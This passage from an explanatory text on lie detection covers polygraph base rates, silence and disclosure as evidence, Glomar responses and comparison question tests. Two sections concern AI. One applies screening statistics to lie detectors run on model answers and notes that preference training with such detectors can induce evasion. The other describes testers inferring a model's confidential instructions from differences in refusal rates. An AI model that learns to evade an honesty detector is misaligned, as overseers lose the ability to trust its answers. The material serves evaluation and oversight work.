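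The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Screening might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but this depends on what employees believe about the test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), Congress directed the department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to revamp its polygraph programme, taking the Council's report into account.

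### Screening compared with investigating one incident

The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation, because detectives usually test only people they already have reason to suspect. The National Research Council compared the 10,000 employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

| Liars who fail | Honest people who fail | Likelihood ratio | Spies among employees who fail | Guilty among suspects who fail |
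|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 5 | 8 of 1,606 (0.5%) | 4,000 of 4,800 (83%) |
| 50% | 3.4% | 15 | 5 of 345 (1.4%) | 2,500 of 2,670 (94%) |
| 20% | 0.4% | 51 | 2 of 41 (5%) | 1,000 of 1,019 (98%) |

The base rate affects the probability that someone who fails the test is lying much more than the test's accuracy does. The National Research Council calculated how many honest people fail for each liar caught, at a threshold that catches half of the liars. With an AUROC of 0.80 and one liar in 1,000 people, the figure is 232. Raising the AUROC to 0.90 reduces it to 70, while keeping the AUROC at 0.80 and raising the base rate to one in 10 reduces it to 2.

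A base rate of one half is high even for an investigation. If one of five suspects took the money and the detective has no reason to favour any of them, the odds that a given suspect is the thief are 1 to 4. Failing the test at the sensitive threshold raises those odds to 5 to 4, or 56 percent, which is far from proof. If the police instead tested all 500 people who work in the building, the base rate would be low, as it is in screening, and a person who failed would have about a 1 percent chance of being the thief.

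After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States held hundreds of detainees captured in Afghanistan, and a sizable share of them may have belonged to Al Qaeda. The base rate among them was probably lower than among criminal suspects but far higher than among laboratory staff. The base rate also depends on the question, since far more employees have told a spouse something classified than have committed espionage.

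The starting odds have to come from evidence other than the test. If the case file leads an examiner to expect guilt, and he questions the suspect in a way that provokes stronger reactions, the test result partly reflects the file. A detective who multiplies odds based on the file by the test's likelihood ratio then counts some of that evidence twice.

### What a second test adds

The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, as they did for Ben's questions. Suppose the agency gives everyone who fails at the sensitive threshold a second, independent test with the same error rates. On average, 6.4 of the 8 spies fail again, along with 256 of the 1,598 loyal employees. A third independent test leaves about 5 spies and 41 loyal employees, so 11 percent of those who fail all three are spies. The single strict test also failed about 40 loyal employees, but it caught only 2 spies.

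This procedure is called serial testing. The agency gives fewer than 12,000 tests in total, instead of the 30,000 it would need to test everyone three times. But a spy who passes any stage is cleared, and about half of the spies do pass one. If the agency tested everyone three times and added up the scores, it could catch about 7 of the 10 spies with the same number of false alarms.

But a second test that merely repeats the first will also repeat some of its errors, as Ben's bridge question did. Suppose that, among those who failed the first test, half of the loyal employees and 90 percent of the spies also fail the second. The second test's likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 instead of 5, and fewer than 1 percent of those who fail both tests are spies.

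Doctors handle the same problem by following a cheap test with a more accurate one of a different kind, as when a biopsy follows a suspicious mammogram. The National Research Council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph to use as the second test in security screening, so the second stage has to be a detailed investigation, which is expensive when 1,606 people need one. Setting the threshold so that fewer people fail the polygraph reduces that number, but then most of the spies pass and are not investigated.

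### Inconclusive results

An examiner who gives no verdict on a subject may be acting sensibly, since a score midway between the two curves is not evidence either way. But leaving these subjects out of a study's results raises the percent correct. The earlier test with an AUROC of 0.8 classifies 72.5 percent of people correctly at its middle threshold. Suppose the examiner declares the middle scores inconclusive, in a band that covers half of the subjects. Of 100 honest people, the examiner now clears 42, wrongly accuses 8 and gives no verdict on 50. Of 100 liars, the examiner correctly accuses 42, wrongly clears 8 and gives no verdict on 50. The examiner can report that 42 out of 50 verdicts were correct, or 84 percent, although the charts contain the same information as before and only 42 percent of subjects received a correct verdict.

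The remedy is to treat "inconclusive" as a third test result, alongside pass and fail. If the examiner counts inconclusive cases as failures, the test catches 92 percent of liars and flags 58 percent of honest people. If the examiner counts them as passes, the figures fall to 42 percent and 8 percent. Both pairs of figures lie on the same ROC curve, so the AUROC does not improve when an examiner calls more cases inconclusive. The National Research Council used this method to compare polygraph studies.

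An inconclusive result also has its own likelihood ratio. In this example the ratio is 1, because liars and honest people are equally likely to get an inconclusive result. If 30 percent of liars and 15 percent of honest people got one, the ratio would be 2, and dropping these cases would throw away evidence.

### A million answers from an AI system

Developers who want to check an AI model's answers for lies face a screening problem, often with an even lower base rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that one existing detector catches roughly 73 percent of lies and flags roughly 1 percent of honest answers. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 73, better than the strict polygraph test's. If it checks a million answers, of which 100 are lies, it flags about 73 lies and 10,000 honest answers. A flagged answer then has about a 0.7 percent chance of being a lie.

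As before, a threshold that catches more lies also raises more false alarms. The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) caught 99.8 percent of lies when it flagged 25 percent of honest answers. On the million answers, it would catch practically every lie but raise 250,000 false alarms. When its threshold allowed no false positives, it still caught 35 percent of lies, but it could still raise false alarms in use. A detector that raises none on 1,000 honest answers could plausibly have an actual false positive rate as high as 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 false alarms in a million answers.

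A false alarm may do much less harm here than in staff screening. If each alarm only prompts someone to spend a minute on the answer, the 10,000 alarms take about 170 hours to review. But the reviewer needs an independent way to check the answer. A second detector with the same rates and independent errors would leave about 53 lies and 100 false alarms, so about a third of the answers still flagged would be lies. Two detectors that read the same internal activity are likely to share many errors, which would make the improvement smaller.

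A developer might mainly want to know whether the model lies at all, rather than which answers are lies. Counting the alarms would not settle this. An honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million answers, give or take 100 by chance, and the model that told 100 lies would set off only about 72 more. If 1 percent of its answers were lies, there would be about 17,200 alarms, far more than chance could explain. But an honest model would set off about as many if the detector's false positive rate on these answers were 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

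## Silence and refusal as evidence

When Ben asks Anna how she crossed the harbour, she might say she would rather not discuss her weekend. She hasn't lied about the bridge, because she has made no claim about it. But Ben can still weigh her refusal as he would an answer, by its likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood ratio of a refusal

Suppose police question 100 suspects, 20 of whom are guilty, and 30 percent of the guilty suspects refuse to answer, compared with 10 percent of the innocent ones. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.10, or 3. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds of guilt from 1:4 to 3:4, which is an increase in probability from 20 percent to about 43 percent. Most of the suspects who refuse are still innocent, because 8 innocent suspects refuse and only 6 guilty ones do.

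The other 86 suspects answer, and 14 of them are guilty, or about 16 percent. Answering has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, so it is weak evidence of innocence. It has to be, because the probability of guilt before the question is a weighted average of the two probabilities after it:

P(guilty) = P(refuse) × P(guilty | refuse) + P(answer) × P(guilty | answer)

The starting figure of 0.20 is a weighted average of the other two probabilities (0.14 × 0.43 + 0.86 × 0.16), so if one of them is above 0.20, the other must be below it. A detective who takes silence as a sign of hiding something and ready answers as a sign of rehearsal is wrong about at least one of the two signs. An answer lowers the probability by less than a refusal raises it only because answers are more common than refusals.

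The 0.78 ratio applies only to the suspect's willingness to talk. What the suspect says, whether a confession, a denial or something in between, is a further signal with its own ratio.

The 30 and 10 percent are invented, but real refusal rates differ by about as much for a reason unrelated to guilt in the case at hand. *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty* (Bibas, 2003) cites a study of police questioning by the criminologist Richard Leo. About 30 percent of suspects with a felony record invoked their right to silence, compared with 11 percent of those with only a misdemeanour record and 8 percent of those with no record. Suspects with a felony record were 3.6 times as likely to stay silent as those with no record, perhaps because they had learned that talking to the police can hurt them.

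If experience fully explains the link between silence and guilt, a detective who already knows a suspect's record learns nothing more about guilt from the suspect's silence. Testing this would require comparing how often guilty and innocent suspects with similar records stay silent. Such figures are hard to collect because the police seldom learn for certain which silent suspects were innocent.

### The disclosure argument

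Silence is much stronger evidence than this under some conditions. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed what happens when a speaker can show or withhold evidence but can't falsify it. They concluded that the listener should assume the worst about whatever the speaker withholds.

Suppose a dealer is selling a used car whose quality is rated from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with all five levels equally likely. The dealer has an inspector's report stating the level, and buyers know the report exists. They pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If no dealer ever showed a report, buyers would expect the average quality, 3, and every car would sell for the price of a level 3 car. Dealers with level 4 or 5 cars could then get a higher price by showing their reports. Once they do, buyers can infer that a silent dealer's car is level 3 or below, and the same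 reasoning applies to the three remaining levels.

| Step | Levels still silent | Quality buyers expect from silence | Who gains by showing the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | nobody |

At the end, only a dealer with the worst car has no reason to show the report, so silence means the car is level 1. Economists call this process unraveling. The number of levels doesn't matter, because in any silent group with more than one level, the dealer with the best car gains by showing the report, since that car is better than the group's average. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes this as the more powerful part of the argument because it shows that full disclosure is the only stable outcome.

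The same reasoning applies to a driver who has just taken a breath test and won't show his employer the printout in his pocket. If the reading had been low, he could have settled the matter by showing it.

### When silence does not mean the worst

The argument depends on the report being impossible to fake. If dealers could only describe their cars, every dealer would claim level 5. Buyers would ignore the claim and expect level 3 from everyone, so a dealer would lose nothing by keeping quiet. Most suspects are in this position, because a guilty suspect can claim to have spent the evening alone at home just as easily as an innocent one who did.

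Disclosure must also be free. If showing the report costs the dealer the value of 1.2 quality levels, the process can stop early. A dealer with a level 5 car still gains by showing it, since 5 − 1.2 is 3.8, more than the 3 that buyers expect. Once level 5 dealers show their reports, buyers expect 2.5 from the silent ones, so level 4 dealers gain by showing theirs too, because they keep 2.8. Buyers then expect 2 from a silent dealer. A level 3 dealer who showed the report would keep only 1.8, so levels 1, 2 and 3 stay silent. A suspect may also have something to lose by disclosing. A man who spent the night of a burglary with a lover has an excellent alibi, but he may not want to use it because it could end his marriage, so his silence doesn't show that he is the burglar.

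The listener must also know that the speaker has the evidence. Suppose half of the dealers never had their cars inspected and can't prove that they didn't. Their cars average level 3. Once the inspected dealers with level 3, 4 and 5 cars have shown their reports, buyers expect a silent dealer's car to be about level 2.6, because most silent dealers have no report. Inspected dealers with level 1 and 2 cars can hide among them. Buyers should still be suspicious of silence, but much less so than if every dealer had a report. Likewise, a missing alibi is weak evidence because innocent people often have no evidence of where they were, as the many mistaken memories in the phone-tracking experiment suggest.

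Finally, the speaker must have something to gain by revealing everything. Ali and colleagues study cases where this is false. If a shopper proves that she would pay up to £90 for a coat, a seller with no competitors will charge her £90, which leaves her no better off than if she hadn't bought it. She may do better by revealing only that her limit falls in some range, or by revealing nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that such games can have a great many stable outcomes, from complete silence to full disclosure.

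One of their applications is health insurance. If customers may show genetic test results to an insurer, the healthy ones might share them, and anyone who refused would look ill. In 2008 the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests, partly out of concern about this pressure to disclose. But Ali and colleagues find that the pressure isn't inevitable with a single insurer. Some stable outcomes leave customers better off than if they could disclose nothing, and others leave them worse off. How much an insurer can infer from a refusal depends on which of these outcomes customers are in.

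### How people interpret silence

The argument also assumes that listeners work through all of these steps. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this assumption in a laboratory with 422 subjects. In each round, a sender saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders couldn't lie about it. They earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Disclosure was free, and receivers knew that every sender had a number, so they should have guessed the lowest one when a sender stayed silent.

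Receivers guessed too high, and senders with low numbers took advantage of this by staying silent. Over the 45 rounds, receivers' guesses didn't converge on the lowest number when they never learned the withheld numbers. When they learned the true number after every round, play slowly moved towards full disclosure. Telling receivers late in the session how often senders had disclosed each number did not have this effect.

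Even the receivers who learned from experience didn't seem to understand the senders any better. Their stated beliefs at the end about what senders did were no more accurate than those of subjects who had received no feedback. They had simply lowered their guesses after rounds in which they guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Many subjects who were naive as receivers also behaved shrewdly when they became senders. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), the published version of the study, found that senders' expectations about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, so the senders who hid low numbers had good reason to.

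A later experiment gives enough detail to calculate how strong silence was as evidence. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, had 120 students play 50 rounds without feedback. In the sessions with one secret number from 1 to 5, senders disclosed as follows.

| Secret number | Share of senders who disclosed it | Share who stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 2 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 73% | 28% |
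| 4 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

Senders were six times as likely to stay silent when their number was 1 or 2 as when it was 3, 4 or 5. Silence therefore raised the probability of a 1 or a 2 from 40 percent to 80 percent, and silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.8. Receivers nevertheless guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if silence were uninformative. Under the experiment's payment rule, a silent sender with a 1 earned about 57 units if the receiver guessed 3, but would have lost about 29 by disclosing the number.

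Real senders didn't disclose everything they should have, so the correct guess was not the 1 that the theory recommends. A receiver who followed Grossman and Milgrom by always assuming the worst would also have been wrong, though by much less. Interpreting a particular silence requires knowing how speakers actually behave.

In other sessions, each sender had two secret numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. A receiver who sees only one number has an obvious reason to wonder about the other. Senders expected this, and disclosed 1s and 2s 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the sessions with one number. But receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3.

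The same pattern appears in markets. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that film studios withheld their weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences didn't fully allow for this. Jin's team suspects that the error persists wherever people rarely learn what was withheld. Police officers are often in that position, but they tend to err in the other direction. According to Bibas, they assume that a silent suspect is guilty, even though suspects can have private reasons to stay silent or lack evidence to offer. The laboratory game deliberately excluded both possibilities.

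### Does a right to silence help innocent suspects?

In the United States, a jury generally may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify, or silence under police questioning, as evidence of guilt. The traditional view, dating back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is that this rule protects only the guilty, because innocent people are eager to explain themselves. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argue that it also protects innocent suspects who never stay silent.

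Their argument concerns innocent people who tell the truth but have no evidence to support it. Suppose 100 suspects have uncorroborated alibis, and half of the suspects are guilty. If juries could hold silence against them, the guilty would have little reason to stay silent, so all 100 would offer an alibi. Hearing one would leave the probability of guilt at 50 percent. Now suppose that juries must disregard silence, and 40 of the 50 guilty suspects choose it. The remaining alibis come from 10 guilty people and 50 innocent ones, so an alibi reduces the probability of guilt to 17 percent. This gives juries more reason to believe the innocent suspects, who say the same thing in both cases.

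A guilty suspect might prefer silence because lying to the police is risky. He doesn't know what evidence they have, and they have no duty to tell him. In one of Seidmann and Stein's examples, a witness remembers the suspect's face but isn't sure whether she saw him at the crime scene or somewhere else. To explain her memory away, a guilty suspect has to guess where else she might have seen him. If he guesses wrong, the prosecution can use the lie against him. Seidmann and Stein accept that rewarding confessions would also separate the guilty from the innocent, but they argue that lighter sentences are generally worse for society than silence.

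Bibas, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, objects that most suspects don't behave this way, since between 80 and 90 percent talk to the police. In a study of 173 suspects by Paul Cassell and Bret Hayman, 12 percent invoked the right to silence, 42 percent incriminated themselves, and 46 percent denied guilt or said something else that didn't incriminate them. He argues that more of the guilty must have lied than stayed silent, unless the police were questioning a great many innocent people.

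These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the right to silence could help. The assumption most favourable to Seidmann and Stein is that all of the roughly 21 silent suspects were guilty and would otherwise have joined the 79 who made non-incriminating statements. If 40 of those 79 were innocent, the right reduced the guilty share of such statements from 60 percent to 49 percent. That would be useful, but a jury would still have little reason to trust an alibi. The effect would be smaller if some silent suspects were innocent, and it would disappear if the guilty ones would otherwise have confessed, because their silence would then replace no lies. Bibas cites estimates that the right and its accompanying warnings reduce confessions by 4 to 16 percent, so at least some of the silence probably replaces confessions.

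He also thinks lying is a better option for suspects than Seidmann and Stein suppose. A believable lie may send detectives after someone else, whereas silence confirms their suspicions. Many lies are too vague to disprove, such as "I've never seen that guy before." None of the 79 suspects in the Cassell and Hayman study had given an alibi that the police could disprove. This is suggestive, but the sample is small. If half of those suspects were lying, the result would be consistent with the police exposing up to about 7 percent of lies.

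The rule against drawing inferences matters only in a jury trial, and few cases reach one. In a 1996 survey of large urban counties that Bibas cites, about 6 percent of felony defendants went to trial, and 1 percent were acquitted. Someone who expects to plead guilty may gain more by confessing early and helping the police than by protecting a defence he will never use. A drug courier, for example, may earn a shorter sentence by completing a delivery under surveillance, but only if she agrees before her associates notice she is missing.

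The weighted average at the start of this section raises another problem. If jurors regard an alibi as evidence of innocence because the guilty tend to stay silent, they should also regard silence as evidence of guilt. In the example with 100 suspects, only guilty people were silent. A jury that obeyed the law would still give each of the 40 silent defendants a 50 percent chance of guilt, while giving the 60 others 17 percent. Its estimates would average 30 percent, though half of the defendants were guilty. The law can require this leniency to make alibis more credible. But Bibas argues that jurors who trust alibis will probably distrust silence, and guilty suspects who foresee this will start talking again. More believable alibis would also tempt them to talk, since a lie would then be more likely to work.

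In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Stein (2008) defends the theory against its critics on empirical and methodological grounds, and argues that no other theory explains the American case law coherently and completely. For example, the right covers what suspects say but not physical evidence such as blood samples. This makes sense if the right is meant to discourage lies, because guilty suspects can imitate an innocent person's story but can't alter their blood. The fit with court decisions supports this reading of the law, but it isn't evidence of what suspects would do without the right. Bibas's figures are stronger evidence on that question.

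Innocent people might also benefit from staying silent themselves. *The benefits of a right to silence for the innocent* (Leshem, 2010) models a jury that sees imperfect evidence of both the suspect's guilt and the truth of the suspect's statement. An innocent suspect who speaks may therefore look like a liar, so silence is safer. Ronald Cotton, who gave the police an honest alibi for the wrong week, is the kind of suspect this model describes. If many innocent people stayed silent for this reason, the likelihood ratio of silence would move closer to 1, and the police would be wrong to treat silence as a sign of guilt. The ratio depends on legal rules and lawyers' advice, so a figure from one country or decade may be wrong for another.

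### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments have a standard way of refusing to answer. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the Central Intelligence Agency for records of its attempts to keep the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and American lawyers still call this a Glomar response.

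The reply hides information only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. Suppose an agency gives it in response to every true rumour and truthfully denies some false ones. The likelihood ratio of the reply is then 1 divided by the share of false rumours that also receive it. The table shows how the reply changes the probability of a rumour that had a 5 percent chance of being true.

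| Share of false rumours that also get the reply | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the rumour is true after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 34% |
| 1% | 100 | 84% |

An agency that denies 99 percent of false rumours therefore nearly confirms any rumour it declines to discuss. A reporter could exploit this by asking about one name after another and noting which ones the agency doesn't deny.

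Such a policy is hard to maintain because of the same pressure that makes car dealers show their reports. The agency would like to deny false and damaging rumours, but each denial makes its next refusal more revealing, so it has to commit in advance to putting up with some of them. The US Navy faced this difficulty with its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand, which had decided not to admit nuclear-armed ships, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the Americans would not say whether it was carrying any. An assurance about that ship might have solved the immediate problem, but it would have made the Navy's silence about other ships more informative.

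An agency that sends identical letters whether a rumour is true or false can still give the secret away if it takes a day to answer when the rumour is false and three weeks when it is true. A person can use the same policy. A manager who never discusses who is applying for a job reveals nothing by declining to discuss Anna. If the manager usually says "No, she isn't" about people who aren't applying, declining to answer about Anna suggests that she is.

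### Refusals by AI models

Developers train language models to decline some requests, and may give a model confidential instructions for a particular job. A model that refuses may therefore be withholding a specific fact, following a rule about the whole topic, or reacting to wording that resembles a dangerous request, as when it won't explain how to "kill" a computer program.

A shop's AI assistant might have instructions to steer customers away from one of ten brands. A tester asks whether its instructions mention the first brand, and it declines to answer. If the developer trained the assistant to neither confirm nor deny anything about its instructions, it would have refused whether or not they mentioned the brand. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the tester has learned only that the topic is off limits.

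The tester can check by asking the same question about all ten brands, changing only the name. Suppose the tester asks each question 50 times, each in a fresh conversation. For nine of the brands, the model usually answers "no" and refuses about 2 times out of 50, but for the tenth it refuses 30 times. A general rule about the topic can't explain the difference, because the topic is the same in every question, and the difference is too large to be chance.

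However, the tenth brand might differ from the others in some innocent way. If it makes rifles and the others make shoes, the model may refuse questions about it more often in any conversation. Asking the question another thousand times would only measure that difference more precisely. A better check is to ask the same model the same ten questions without the shop's instructions. If it still refuses 60 percent of the time for the rifle maker, the instructions are probably not the cause, but if it refuses 4 percent of the time for every brand, they probably are.

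Even then, the tester knows only that the instructions affect how the model treats the tenth brand. The instructions might be to disparage the brand, or they might include a note from the shop's lawyers about a court case. The refusal also isn't a lie, and a test that scores a model's answers can't score it. But a tester who drops refusals from the results loses the most informative responses in the set. An examiner who drops inconclusive polygraph charts makes the same mistake if liars produce more of them.

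A developer with a legitimate secret, such as a customer's private data, can protect it by making the model refuse equally often whether or not the secret is there. In the shop's case, the model would decline the question for all ten brands, including the nine that aren't in its instructions. As with the Navy's silence, the drawback is that people with harmless questions get less help.

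## Polygraph tests that compare reactions to different questions

A suspect who refuses to talk gives the police only one signal. If he agrees to answer, they can attach sensors to him and record how his body reacts to each question.

### The machine and what it records

The polygraph grew out of William Marston's report in 1917 that blood pressure rises when people lie. Marston took separate readings with a doctor's cuff, but in 1921 John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that recorded blood pressure and breathing continuously. His protégé Leonarde Keeler made the machine portable and later added a measure of the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Courts were wary of such tests, and in 1923 an appeals court in Washington refused to let a murder defendant rely on Marston's test because scientists had not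 generally accepted it.

A modern polygraph records breathing with bands around the chest and abdomen, sweating with electrodes on the fingers, and changes in blood pressure with a cuff on the arm. Many examiners add a sensor for blood flow in a fingertip.

Critics and defenders agree that the machine does not detect lies. The psychologist David Lykken, a leading critic, called it a recorder of bodily responses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' obituary, *David Lykken and the Polygraph*. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph tests for sex offenders in Britain, says much the same in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate with Aldert Vrij. Any lie detection comes from choosing the questions and comparing the reactions to them.

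Early examiners compared an accusation ("Did you take the money?") with a neutral question ("Is today Tuesday?"). Almost anyone reacts more to an accusation, and Grubin and Vrij both reject this format. In 1947 the Chicago examiner John Reid proposed comparing the accusation with another uncomfortable question instead. This became the comparison question test. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) report in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* that it is now the most common polygraph test in criminal cases, and they found examiners living in 65 countries. About half of US states admit the results in court if both sides agree beforehand, and New Mexico has admitted them without an agreement since 1975.

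### How a comparison question test works

Suppose someone has taken £2,000 from a restaurant safe, and the police test a waiter named Daniel. The examiner begins with an interview that may last an hour or more. He explains the sensors, listens to Daniel's account and reads out every question in advance, so that surprise doesn't cause a reaction. He may also ask Daniel to pick a number and deny having picked it, and then announce the number to convince him that the machine will expose a lie.

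The examiner also has to set up the comparison questions, such as whether Daniel has ever taken something that didn't belong to him. Nearly everyone has, but the examiner implies that only the kind of person who would rob a safe would say yes. So Daniel says no, and is probably lying or at least unsure. The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks three types of question.

| Type | Example | Expected reaction if innocent | Expected reaction if guilty |
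|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Are you sitting down? | Weak | Weak |
| Comparison | Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours? | Strong | Moderate |
| Relevant | Did you take the money from the safe? | Moderate | Strong |

The irrelevant questions let Daniel's body settle and usually don't count towards the result. The examiner typically asks three relevant and three comparison questions, and goes through the whole list several times, pausing after each answer.

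Under a widely used scoring system, the examiner compares each relevant question with a nearby comparison question, separately for each bodily measure. Scores run from −3, if the reaction to the relevant question was much stronger, to +3, if the reaction to the comparison question was much stronger. Three relevant questions, three measures and three repetitions produce 27 scores, so the total can range from −81 to +81. Under one common rule, a total of −6 or below counts as deceptive, +6 or above as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive. A person can therefore fail with an average score of only −0.22 per comparison, because small differences add up when they recur.

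If he fails, the examiner usually tells him so and questions him further, and many confessions come at this stage.

### Why an innocent person can fail

The test assumes that a guilty person worries most about the relevant question and an innocent person about the comparison question. A simple model shows what the comparison can and cannot correct. Suppose that a subject's reaction to a question is k × c, where c is how much the question worries him and k is how strongly his body reacts to worry. The difference between his two reactions is then

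D = k × [c(comparison) − c(relevant)]

A positive D points to honesty, and a negative D to a lie. Someone who sweats easily has a large k, which moves D further from zero but doesn't change its sign. The comparison corrects for how strongly a person reacts in general, as Ben's questions about York corrected for Anna's poor memory. It doesn't correct for differences in what people worry about, as these invented cases show.

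| Subject | Worry about comparison question | Worry about relevant question | D if k = 1 | D if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and calm | 5 | 2 | +3 | +6 |
| Innocent and afraid of a false accusation | 5 | 8 | −3 | −6 |
| Guilty | 5 | 8 | −3 | −6 |
| Guilty, but hiding a worse theft | 9 | 8 | +1 | +2 |

Even if Daniel is innocent, he may know that his manager suspects him and that he could lose his job if he fails the test. The relevant question then worries him more than having stolen sweets as a boy, and his chart looks like a thief's. Conversely, a thief may pass if his comparison question happens to touch on a bigger, undiscovered crime.

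Even a minority of frightened innocent people can make a failed test much weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose the test fails 80 percent of guilty people, 10 percent of calm innocent people and 60 percent of frightened innocent people. If all the innocent people are calm, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 8. If one in five of them is frightened, the false positive rate doubles to 20 percent and the ratio falls to 4.

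Nobody knows how many innocent subjects are frightened in this way. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. Higher stakes could improve the test by making guilty people more afraid of the relevant question, or weaken it by making innocent people more afraid of it. Only one laboratory experiment the Council reviewed had stakes that mattered to subjects' lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to settle the question.

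Vrij objects that no solid theory explains why the test should work. He compares the test to an airport scanner whose operators don't know which dangerous materials it can detect. According to Vrij, Charles Honts, the psychologist who led the 2021 meta-analysis, accepts that the theory is lacking but thinks this matters little if the test works. Grubin disagrees with both. He says the test measures responses linked to memory and mental effort, and that something a person has actually experienced tends to produce a stronger response than an accusation alone. This could explain why many innocent people react only moderately to the relevant question. But it doesn't predict how threatening an accusation has to be before it produces a stronger response than the memory of a petty theft, which an examiner would need to know to judge whether the test suits a particular suspect.

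### The examiner's influence

The balance of worry also depends on the examiner. Vrij says research shows that examiners who believe a suspect is guilty stress the relevant questions, which makes the suspect more likely to fail. Examiners who believe the suspect is innocent stress the comparison questions. Grubin gave O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted of murder in 1995, as an example of the test working. He said Simpson had badly failed two comparison question tests that his lawyers never released. Vrij replied that this didn't surprise him, because most people assumed Simpson was guilty and the examiner probably did too.

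A second examiner who scores the charts without knowing the case can correct biased scoring. But if the first examiner's manner made the suspect more anxious about the relevant question, the chart already reflects that anxiety. To prevent this, the first examiner would have to know nothing about the evidence, which is difficult when he has to discuss the case with the suspect beforehand.

The test also depends on misleading the subject. The examiner presents the comparison question as serious, but he expects a lie and will count a strong reaction to it in the subject's favour. If Daniel had read about the method, he would know that his answer about past thefts doesn't matter. If he were innocent, he might then stop worrying about that question, which would make him more likely to fail. According to Vrij, the British Psychological Society opposed polygraph testing because of this deception.

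One alternative to the ordinary comparison question is the directed lie, in which the examiner tells the subject to answer "no" to a question such as "Have you ever broken a traffic law?" and explains that he wants to see what a lie looks like. The examiner deceives the subject less and doesn't have to guess whether the answer is a lie. In the experiments covered by the meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues, directed lies had an average effect of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for ordinary comparison questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was wider when field studies were included, at 0.61 compared with 0.71, but all of the field results came from ordinary comparison questions, and field studies generally report higher accuracy.

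### The National Research Council's accuracy findings

The National Research Council based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, all about specific incidents. The laboratory studies provided 52 sets of results from 3,099 tests, mostly on students, military trainees and other volunteers. In a typical study, some subjects committed a mock crime and denied it, while others were innocent. The seven field studies used 582 tests from the files of police forces and polygraph examiners.

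| Results | Median AUROC | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 laboratory sets | 0.86 | Middle half from 0.81 to 0.91 |
| 37 laboratory sets using comparison questions | 0.85 | Middle half from 0.83 to 0.90 |
| 7 field sets | 0.89 | Full range from 0.71 to just under 1 |

The overall laboratory figure of 0.86 includes 13 data sets from concealed information tests, which check whether a person recognizes details of the crime, so 0.85 is the better estimate for the comparison question test.

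These figures are AUROCs, and the National Research Council warns that they don't translate into percent correct. Grubin treated them as percentages in the CREST debate, when he said the Council had reported accuracy of 80 to 90 percent for tests about a single issue. If the scores of liars and honest people follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 means that an examiner who gives everyone a verdict is right about 77 percent of the time with a threshold midway between the two curves. If he sets the threshold so that only 10 percent of honest people fail, he catches about 57 percent of liars.

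At thresholds where roughly 10 percent of honest subjects failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 percent to 100 percent across studies. Half of the laboratory data sets had 48 subjects or fewer, so luck explains some of this variation, but the Council thought the differences were too large to be luck alone. It looked for other explanations, such as the type of test and the quality of the study, with little success. The more recent studies did not find higher accuracy than the older ones.

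The Council concluded that tests about specific incidents can separate lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It limited this conclusion to people who resemble those in the studies and have no training in countermeasures (ways of beating the test). It also judged that most of the relevant research fell below the standard American science agencies normally require for funding.

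Polygraph tests are probably less accurate in ordinary use than in either laboratory experiments or field studies. Medical tests seldom perform as well in general practice as in their first trials, because the trials use clear-cut cases and expert staff. Similarly, subjects in polygraph experiments know exactly whether they committed the mock crime and take the test soon afterwards, and the examiners are better trained than most. Field studies involve real suspects, but they leave out cases in which nobody established the truth, and the examiners often knew the evidence before the test.

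The Council expected accuracy to be even lower in staff screening. A relevant question such as "Have you had any unauthorized foreign contacts?" is about as general as a comparison question, so reactions to the two may differ less. The Council found only one field study of screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

### The dispute between Honts and Iacono

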